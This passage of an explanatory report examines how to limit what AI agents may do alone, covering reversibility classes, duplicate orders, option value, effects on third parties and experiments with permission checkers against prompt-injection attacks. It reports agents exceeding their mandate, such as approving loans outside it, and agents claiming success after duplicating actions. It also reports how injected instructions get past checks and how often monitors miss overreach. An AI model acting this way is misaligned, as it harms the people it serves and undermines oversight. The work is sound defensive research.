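Tomašev and colleagues go furthest on reversibility. They want irreversible tasks to have stricter liability rules and a "steeper" authority gradient, meaning a larger gap in authority between the one who delegates and the one who acts. But they also warn that a steep gradient can discourage the junior party from questioning a bad instruction, as happens in aviation and medicine. A company would most want its agent to object when a task is irreversible, so a steeper gradient could make some mistakes more likely.

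They identify a related risk in long chains of agents, where each agent may carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a fixed safety rule. A small misunderstanding by the first agent can then pass through the others unchallenged. They want agents to stop and ask about ambiguous requests, even ones that seem technically safe. That would help with harms that the grant has no field for, but it depends on the agent's judgement, and the framework gives no numerical threshold for when to stop.

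Some official rules use a single tier instead. Under standards from NIST, the US standards agency, federal bodies rate the possible harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. The whole system then gets the highest of the three ratings, which, unlike an average, can't hide one severe risk. But the tier determines which security measures the system needs, not what an agent may spend or delete. A separate NIST control requires least privilege, which means giving users, and programs acting for them, only the access their tasks need. The organisation still has to work out what each task needs.

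The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, sets limits on separate dimensions and adds a risk threshold. Organisations may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may use no more than those purposes require. A company that collected addresses for deliveries can't assume that its agent may use them for advertising. If a planned use is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must assess that risk beforehand. The assessment covers the people the data describes, even if they never dealt with the company, so the GDPR covers part of the affected-parties dimension that the payment standards leave out.

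A company that wants all four dimensions in one grant could build on RFC 9396, which lets each service define its own fields. For its customer-email tool, the company could add fields for the maximum number of recipients, the permitted subject and a delay during which a person can cancel the message. A server that follows the standard must reject any request containing a field it doesn't recognise, so the company would have to update the server before its agents could use the new limits.

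## Measuring reversibility and effects on other people

A grant can express money in dollars and targets as a list of names, but reversibility and effects on other people have no natural unit. A company that adds fields for them has to decide what to write there.

### Restoring a system and undoing an effect

Suppose the purchasing agent emails a confidential price list to a supplier and then deletes the file. A backup can restore the file, but the supplier has still read it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from changes to the outside world, which it can only partly roll back. A tool that "rewinds" an agent may therefore do no more than remove the record of the email from the agent's context.

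*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the acting party must already be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

Restoring an earlier version exactly can still do damage if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, added a later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions instead removed only the program's edit, but a person had to resolve the conflict when both edits were on the same line.

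Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The table gives their suggested rule for each class, with examples for the purchasing agent.

| Class | Can the effect be undone? | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | Act alone | Look up a supplier |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private note after saving the old version |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Place an order that the supplier takes back for a fee |
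| R3 | Only with outside help or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Change who can log in to the supplier database |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | Email a customer |

An action the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. Of the 536 agent tools in the draft list, 333 change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 are in R4.

The class can depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a richer editor.

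*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead scores reversibility from 0 to 1. Its program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. The program blocks the action if the score is below 0.8.

They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, while the two stronger ones got worse, probably because the program also blocked correct actions that could not be undone. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocking may still have been worthwhile in some cases where scores fell.

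### Preparing an undo, or holding the action back

Software often has to prepare an undo before it acts, because the action destroys the information that the undo needs. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool has three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, such as a copy of a database. The second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. External emails and payments have no third part, so the system holds them back until every agent ahead in the queue has finished.

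A compensating transaction, such as cancelling a hotel room for a fee, offsets an earlier action without necessarily restoring the original state. Database engineers use them in "sagas", which split a long job into small steps and pair each with a compensating operation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises a system in which a language model finds the compensating operation and its inputs, because the model can make them up. It is safer to choose the operation when installing the tool.

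*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with staging (preparing a change without letting it take effect) and delayed commitment (releasing the change only once the rest of the job is ready). In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then writes a confirmation email. The bookings go through at once because the software can cancel them. The email is held, and the agent gets a reply that the email is in the queue. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

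With a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call, Atomix completed 17 of 30 shop tasks (57%) without leftover effects, while six other methods completed 0 to 7%. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This depends on someone labelling the email tool as irreversible, and a company still needs a separate check on whether each email is correct.

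Rollback mechanisms are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

### When nobody knows whether the action happened

If the purchasing agent sends an order and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the order failed. The table shows three possibilities.

| What happened | What the agent sees | If it places a new order | If it repeats the order with the same identifier |
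|---|---|---|---|
| The order never arrived | A timeout | One order | One order |
| The order arrived, but the reply got lost | A timeout | Two orders | One order |
| The order is still on its way | A timeout | Two orders | One order |

Checking the supplier's list of orders before trying again solves the second case but not the third, because a slow order isn't on the list yet. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the third case. Suppose an agent always reorders within an hour if the first order never reached the supplier. If the first order instead takes two hours, the agent sees the same thing during that first hour, so it still reorders and ends up with two orders. To prevent this, the agent needs either a known maximum delay or a stable request identifier (also called an idempotency key), a code that stays the same on every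 attempt so that the supplier's system can recognise a repeat and not carry it out again.

Li tested nine models in simulated services. The six most capable duplicated 0.5% of actions when only the reply was lost, but 56% when the request was still on its way. Letting every service accept identifiers cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Waiting helped much less when delays varied widely, and even a policy of waiting an hour got only 84% of cases right. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

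Identifiers prevent duplicates only if the service recognises them. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *UndoBench* that two small models completed 84% of ordinary tasks but recovered from a lost reply in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simply retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Identifiers prevented every duplicate in the three test tasks whose services recognised them, but most of the other services had no such protection.

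The ordering tool should also attach the identifier, rather than leaving this to the model. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), one model reused the correct identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, irrelevant one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key".

Revoking a grant has similar limits. Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation can stop an agent from reading more data or trying again, but it doesn't cancel a request that another company has already received. So a manager who stops the purchasing agent also needs a list of its unfinished orders, including those with unknown outcomes, and has to ask each supplier about them.

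### Why waiting has a value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave an economic reason to treat irreversible decisions differently. Their examples were environmental, but the reasoning also applies to the five-year toner contract.

Suppose the contract saves the company $100 in the first year. After that, toner prices are equally likely to stay high or fall. If they stay high, the contract saves another $400; if they fall, it costs $300 more than buying elsewhere. The company will know which after a year, and can still sign then.

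| Choice | First year | Later, if prices stay high | Later, if prices fall | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sign | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sign now | $100 | $400 | −$300 | $150 |
| Wait, then decide | $0 | $400 | $0 | $200 |
| Sign now, with a free exit after a year | $100 | $400 | $0 | $300 |

Waiting is worth $50 more than signing now because the company can avoid the bad outcome, but a manager who compares only the first two rows would sign. If the company can exit for free, signing now is best. So even at the same price, whether the company should sign now or wait depends on whether it can get out of the contract.

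OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses that term for the $50 gain from waiting instead of making the best immediate commitment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the original measure of quasi-option value, which compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. Without new information, the company would sign after a year and expect to save $50, so the information is worth $200 − $50 = $150. The company gives up $100 in first-year savings by waiting, so its net gain is $50. If the first-year saving were above $150, signing now would be better.

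This reasoning doesn't assume that the company dislikes risk, but it does require uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A purchasing agent can often wait an hour with little loss, but waiting helps only if somebody checks the stock or reads the contract in the meantime. Waiting can also be irreversible, as the OECD points out about climate policy. The same is true of delaying a warning about a dangerous product.

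Economists have debated how general the result is. It holds for all-or-nothing choices such as signing a contract. Earlier work suggested that it often fails when the decision is how much to commit, but Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. *The irreversibility effect and agency conflicts* (2013) finds that caution is justified in more circumstances when the principal and the agent have conflicting interests. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that people commit less when they expect to learn more.

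The size of the effect varies. A study of Costa Rican forests, cited by the OECD, found that the effect mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. The theory therefore justifies asking a separate question about irreversible actions, but not refusing all of them.

### Who else bears the effects

A principal can accept its own losses. If a company lets its agent risk $500 on a doubtful part, the company gets the benefit and pays for any mistake. But the company can't consent on a customer's behalf to the risk that the customer's address will leak. Insurance or compensation changes who pays afterwards, not whether the customer agreed. A large budget therefore doesn't give the agent permission to affect other people, and the grant needs a separate limit on those effects.

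There are several ways to measure that limit, and each has gaps.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | How far a message spreads | One email to one supplier that contains the details of 40,000 customers |
| Relationship | Whether people expect to deal with the company | Serious harm to people close to it, such as employees |
| Vulnerability | How badly the same mistake could hurt someone | People whose circumstances the company doesn't know |
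| Personal data | Harm from disclosure | A small firm that unfairly loses an order |
| Consent | Whether people agreed to this use | People who agreed without understanding the terms |

A limit on the number of recipients is the easiest to enforce, but the company should also count the people whom a message describes. Limits based on vulnerability are harder to enforce, because the agent would need customers' health data to know which of them are ill. Tomašev and colleagues note more generally that tasks which need a lot of context expose more private information. The company could instead give the agent a flag meaning "a person should handle this customer", without the reason.

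An agent can't be required to get consent for every effect it has on other people. It doesn't need a supplier's consent to give an order to a cheaper rival, for example, though the supplier has a better claim to a fair comparison of offers. Consent matters more when the agent uses someone's personal data or commits them to something.

The same information can also be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. By this test, an agent may give a customer's address to a courier but not to a marketing firm, even though both messages have one recipient and contain the same data.

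Zhou and Zhang survey several attempts to build this into agents. One system limits the private data an agent receives for a particular conversation, another keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks, and others predict what a user would be willing to share in a given context. These predictions are more useful for the user's own data than for other people's, because a user's willingness to share a colleague's address does not mean the colleague consents.

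Context also shouldn't widen a grant by itself. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent is allowed to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't make him an authorised recipient.

### Can anyone score these dimensions reliably?

There are good reasons to doubt that people can rate reversibility consistently. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings were also unstable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched. This was not an independent test, but if a co-author disagrees with about half the labels, a company's staff probably won't agree on them either. There is no comparable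 test here for ratings of effects on other people, where raters would have to weigh a stranger's privacy against a small firm's lost income.

However, a coarse score is enough for a grant, which only has to separate what the agent may do alone from what it must ask about or may not do, and block anything that nobody has classified. People can disagree about whether an action is R3 or R4 and still agree that the agent should ask first. Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with the safety hints that come with 481 of the tools. The classes differed for 118 tools (25%), but whether the agent should ask for approval differed for only 61 (13%).

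This reply is mostly right, but refusing unknown actions doesn't help when an action has been confidently mislabeled. For 20 of those 61 tools, the hints would have let the agent act alone where the draft labels required approval.

Coarse categories also cause many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. A company can reduce the interruptions by making narrow exceptions for routine actions. For example, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts every intended message to an outsider in R4, but a purchasing agent that had to ask before sending each order would save little work. The company could exempt standard orders to approved suppliers, because these messages reveal almost nothing and affect few people, even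 though they can't be unsent.

### A complete grant for the purchasing agent

The grant below uses such exceptions. Its amounts are illustrative, and the company should set its own from past orders.

| Part of the grant | Terms |
|---|---|
| Principal and purpose | The company authorises the agent to buy office supplies and spare parts. The purchasing manager is responsible for the grant. |
| Duration | One month, with no automatic renewal. |
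| Money | Up to $500 an order and $5,000 in total, before refunds. Each order counts at its full value, including delivery and any later payments it commits the company to. |
| Targets | The agent may order listed types of goods from 25 approved suppliers. It may read those suppliers' records and contracts, but not change or delete them. |
| Reversibility: alone | The agent may place orders that the supplier must take back within 14 days at a cost of no more than $25. It may also spend up to $300 of the total on goods that the company can't return. |
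| Reversibility: with approval | The purchasing manager must approve any other non-returnable order and any commitment longer than a month. |
| Affected parties: suppliers | The agent may send approved suppliers standard order forms, without customer data. For orders above $200, it must compare three offers if three suppliers sell the item. |
| Affected parties: customers | The agent may draft a message to one customer about that customer's own late delivery. A customer-service employee decides whether to send it, and handles flagged customers personally. |
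| Number of actions | Up to 20 orders and 10 draft messages a day. |
| Delay | Software holds each order for 15 minutes, then checks stock and looks for duplicates before sending it. |
| Unknown outcomes | The ordering tool uses one identifier for every attempt. If the supplier's system doesn't recognise identifiers, the agent may not try again. The money stays reserved, and the agent may not buy a substitute until the purchasing manager knows what happened. |
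| Delegation | None. |
| Revocation | The purchasing manager or the IT duty officer can stop the agent at any time. Software then discards held orders and drafts, and lists every order already sent so that staff can try to cancel it. |
| Everything else | The agent must refuse and ask. The purchasing manager can extend the grant in writing, but only for a named action and period. |

The agent can no longer take any of the three cheap but harmful actions on its own. It can't delete supplier records or email customers, and it needs the purchasing manager's approval to buy the printer with the five-year toner contract.

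A program between the agent and its tools can check most of these terms if it gets the return conditions from the company's signed contracts, not from the agent's summary of them. It can't easily check whether a message is only about one customer's delivery, so the draft should use a fixed template, with the name and order number filled in from the company's records.

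## Experiments on enforcing agent permissions

To test a program that sits between an agent and its tools, researchers usually give agents made-up office or banking tasks and plant harmful instructions in the material the agents read. They then count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agents still finish. They need the second count because a program that refused every request would stop every attack.

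### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested a system called the Agentic Principal Chain. It assumes that an attacker may fully control the model, so all its checks run outside the model. A signed record sets the agent's scope at the start of a session: the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, and the combinations of actions it may not. Each action then has to pass six checks:

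1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is in scope, doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions in the session, and stays under every ceiling.
3. The request belongs to the current task and policy version, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. A person has approved this exact action, if its impact score is high.
5. The log that records the action is working.
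6. The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

The second check includes six separate limits on delegation depth, cumulative blast radius (roughly, the total damage the agent's actions could do), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. When one agent delegates to another, none of these limits can rise.

None of the ceilings limits how much money the agent pays out. The system could limit a purchasing agent to two payments, as one of Muruaga's tests does with transfers, but it doesn't check the amounts, so both could be for $50,000. The company would still need its ordering tool to check the $500 limit.

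A weighted score, by contrast, determines when an action needs human approval. It adds up the action's irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, each rated from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight that the organisation chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, a supplier deletion that scores 0.43 would need no approval. It would still count towards the ceiling on irreversible effects, so the agent could make a few such deletions without approval before the system blocked the rest.

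### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, is about delegation. Each resource has a blast score, which by default gives 40% of the weight to how many people and systems it affects, 40% to irreversibility and 20% to data sensitivity. If R(i) is the set of resources in agent i's scope, β(i) is its ceiling and c(i) is the amount already used, the agent can reach

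BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β(i) − c(i)}.

According to the theorem, BR(i) is a subset of BR(i − 1), so an agent can't reach anything that the agent above it couldn't. The theorem holds if scope only narrows, each agent inherits the amount already used, and every agent in the chain uses the same blast scores.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2. On Muruaga's illustrative scores, the remaining 0.8 is enough to reach a customer's record (0.72) but not the production database (0.88). The default rule cuts the ceiling to 70% at each delegation, so if the purchasing agent delegates to a shipping agent, the shipping agent has 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is too little to reach the customer's record.

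Like other attenuation rules, the theorem compares each agent only with the one above it, so it doesn't protect a shared allowance. Two shipping agents, each with 0.5 left, could together use 1.0, more than the purchasing agent's 0.8.

The second theorem, Composition Soundness, is about combinations. It has four assumptions:

- Every forbidden outcome requires some specific pair of action types.
- The list of forbidden pairs includes at least one such pair for each outcome.
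- The system checks actions one at a time.
- The list doesn't change during a session.

Under these assumptions, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the system refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. A similar result holds for longer sequences in which no single pair is forbidden.

The proof is simple, and it leaves the hard part, choosing which pairs of actions to forbid, to whoever writes the list. Forbidding a pair can also block legitimate actions. A rule against reading customer records and then emailing outsiders would stop a leak, but it would also stop the agent from giving a courier one delivery address.

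### Results by kind of harm

Muruaga first used two public collections of attacks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. Each case supplied the agent's earlier steps, and the system either allowed or blocked a harmful next action. No model made any decisions in these tests, so every attack counts as a success when there are no checks. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of attack | No checks | Complete list of forbidden pairs | Incomplete list |
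|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent Security Bench: disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent Security Bench: stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |

The system blocked every attempt at data theft in InjecAgent but let through about 308 of the 510 attempts at direct harm. Those attacks each needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take, and nothing in its earlier actions triggered a block. Testing only for data theft would have missed these failures.

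The gap doesn't seem to be limited to forbidden pairs. Muruaga also simulated a simplified version of SEAgent, which tracks sensitive information. On the same InjecAgent cases, 1.7% of the thefts and 59.2% of the direct attacks succeeded.

Even the protection against theft depended on a complete list. Removing one pair from the InjecAgent list let through 39.9% of the thefts, about 217 cases. In the other collection, the stealthy attacks that got past the complete list involved two types of export tool that were labelled as ordinary writing in the test. An existing pair would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly.

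Muruaga then ran live agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. To imitate a compromised model, the test software inserted a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one. The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and covered 609 combinations of task and attack. With the checks, no attempt to send data or money out succeeded, compared with 75% to 100% without them, depending on the setting. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment.

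Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's task, such as adding a calendar event. The other four deleted files and succeeded because the list had no pair for reading and then deleting. Muruaga's office list had covered 100% of the harmful outcomes identified beforehand, so a perfect coverage score only means that the list covers the harmful outcomes its author thought of.

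The benchmarks provide little evidence about the six ceilings. Muruaga attributes the blocked AgentDojo attacks to forbidden combinations, approvals and the declared purpose. The ceilings matter mainly in 99 constructed delegation scenarios and a set of attacks that Muruaga designed, where they worked as intended. These results show that the software follows its rules, but not that separate ceilings prevent more harm than a joint budget would. One of the designed attacks succeeded because it was spread over two sessions and the system keeps no history between them.

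The checks also stopped agents from finishing legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of task and attack and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the share of user tasks completed.

| Setting | No checks | Refuse whatever needs approval | Simulated person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
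| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when no person was involved and by 8.6 points when one was. Muruaga had already corrected faulty rules found in trial runs, so a company's first attempt would probably reduce completion by more.

### Progent and rules about individual actions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the details of each action. A rule can allow messages to only one recipient, or searches for only one sender's emails. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more, but ordinary code enforces them.

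A logic solver compares each revision with the rules it would replace. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, they take effect automatically. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's account name, the model can narrow permission to send messages so that it covers only that account. Revisions that allow more need approval. A hidden instruction may lead the model to propose a wider rule, but that rule would still need approval because the instruction can't change the solver's comparison.

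In the version revised in May 2026, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

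The 39.9% is an outdated measure of how vulnerable agents are, because the agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of newer models that Anthropic commissioned from a testing company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models at the time and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automated permission checks, the figures were 0% and 5.83%. These results show that the benefit of an outside check depends heavily on the model, but they can't be combined with the AgentDojo results to show a trend, because the attacks were different.

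Muruaga also compared the two systems directly, using hand-written rules and an earlier version of Progent. Neither system let any attack through. Agents completed 59.7% of banking tasks with Progent and 58.8% with the Agentic Principal Chain. For office tasks, the rates were 88.5% and 86.7%, respectively. A company could reasonably use both, because Progent can reject a message to the wrong recipient, and the Agentic Principal Chain can reject two actions that are acceptable separately but harmful together.

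### Rules set by users and choices predicted by software

Both systems need someone to decide what the agent may do. Users could do this themselves if the rules were about consequences they understand, such as spending money or deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software.

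The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day with 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

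| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action. It was also 14.5 points lower than the model-review group's, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

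The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which leaves the decision until the agent is about to act. Participants then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to review every action. The experiment doesn't show why their approval rate was higher. Participants had nothing real at stake, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

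The categories were also broad. Booking the airport ride that the user wanted and buying the lounge pass both counted as spending, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited both. But this doesn't explain the choices about private information. Every action in that category was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything the user had asked for, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable because they didn't know which actions were coming, but it gave them little protection.

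Software also has to identify which consequences a tool can have. In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify tools from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to predict the answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with various tools. They combined a language model, o3-mini, with a method that finds users who made similar choices. The combination predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It reached 94.4% on the decisions it was most confident about, but those were only about a quarter of the total.

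Users in the test data granted 69.3% of the requests (5,244 of 7,563), so software that always granted access would have been right that often. Without any record of a user's earlier choices, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. Adding the user's decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised this to 77.7%.

Wrongly granting a request is worse than wrongly refusing one, because shared data is hard to take back. The full system granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused (about 350 of 2,319). People disagreed most about sensitive items such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, where a wrong guess could do the most damage. Prediction therefore seems much less useful for passwords than for film preferences.

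### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. It finds that the research emphasises fixed enforcement, while the commercial agents tend to offer a model's judgement as the only alternative to constant permission prompts.

The best evidence for fixed rules is that they can hold even when the model fails completely, as in Muruaga's AgentDojo test. *Janus* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a model approved loans. The model obeyed the limits of its mandate when its instructions stated them. Without those instructions, it approved six loans outside the mandate, three of them without any attack, but a fixed check refused all six.

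But the check relied on the amount that the model declared. In two further tests, a stand-in approved everything. The check blocked every loan declared above the limit, 20 in one test and 21 in the other, but it let through four loans in the first and three in the second whose declared amounts were too low, and these were paid. A lender should therefore take the amount from the application itself.

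One argument for model judgement is that the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on context. Uploading code to a company's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public site could leak it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a separate model to make such distinctions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent's arguments can't lead it to approve something.

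In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the model blocked 89% of the same commands. Unlike the model, the testers did worse in longer sessions. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people to approve every action, but it doesn't compare the model with fixed rules. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also sells the product.

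In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it irreversibly overwrite the project's history.

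A 17% miss rate is too high for irreversible actions. If the misses were independent, an agent that attempted four such actions would have about a 53% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83⁴). Anthropic later strengthened the model after tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 8.6-point fall in completed tasks in Muruaga's test, because it is measured per action rather than per task. At 0.4% per action, about 8% of tasks with 20 actions would have at least one wrong block, although the agent can usually find another way to finish.

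A written grant can also help a model that checks permissions, because the model has less need to guess what a vague request covers. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines an action as authorised only if everything it explicitly targets is on the list of things the task may change.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) proposes combining fixed prohibitions with decisions based on context. Some actions are always forbidden. Others are normally allowed but blocked if they don't fit the user's purpose, or normally denied but allowed if they clearly fit it. If the context is unclear, the system postpones the action.

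Allowing a normally denied action is the riskiest part of this scheme, because an attacker may have written some of the context. It also fits poorly with Zhou and Zhang's principle that context alone shouldn't widen a grant. A system could satisfy that principle if someone approved the exceptions in advance and the model decided only whether one applied.

Anthropic combines the two approaches. Its permission checker is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. It also ignores user rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the check. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about actions that no fixed rule covers.

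For the purchasing agent, a model could check whether a draft message is really about one customer's delivery, which is hard to do with fixed rules. The model should only be able to block the draft or refer it to a person.

None of these studies tested the same agents on the same tasks under fixed rules alone, a model's judgement alone, and both together. A company could run that test on copies of its own systems. It should report the results separately for money, targets, reversibility and affected parties, because an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. For example, 29.2% of attacks got past the Agentic Principal Chain across all 1,054 InjecAgent cases, but the rate was 0% for theft and 60.4% for direct harm.

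## Usage data, surveys and incidents from deployed agents

Experiments show which attacks a permission system blocks, but not what agents do in ordinary work or how closely people watch them. The companies that make agents have the best records of both, though they choose what to publish.

### What agents do and how much people check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the broadest data, covering 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made by other companies' software using Anthropic's models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

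Claude classified the calls from their context, and it couldn't tell real actions from tests. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. These percentages also don't show how often a person was involved in the irreversible calls.

Irreversible actions are only 0.8% of calls because agents make many harmless calls for each one that matters. At that rate, an agent that needs 250 calls to finish a job would take two irreversible actions on average. The share was higher among the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's draft list, at 21%, probably because an email tool appears on a list once however rarely agents use it. A company deciding how often its agent should ask for approval needs to know the number of irreversible actions per job, not their share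 of all calls.

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks and 87% on the simplest ones.

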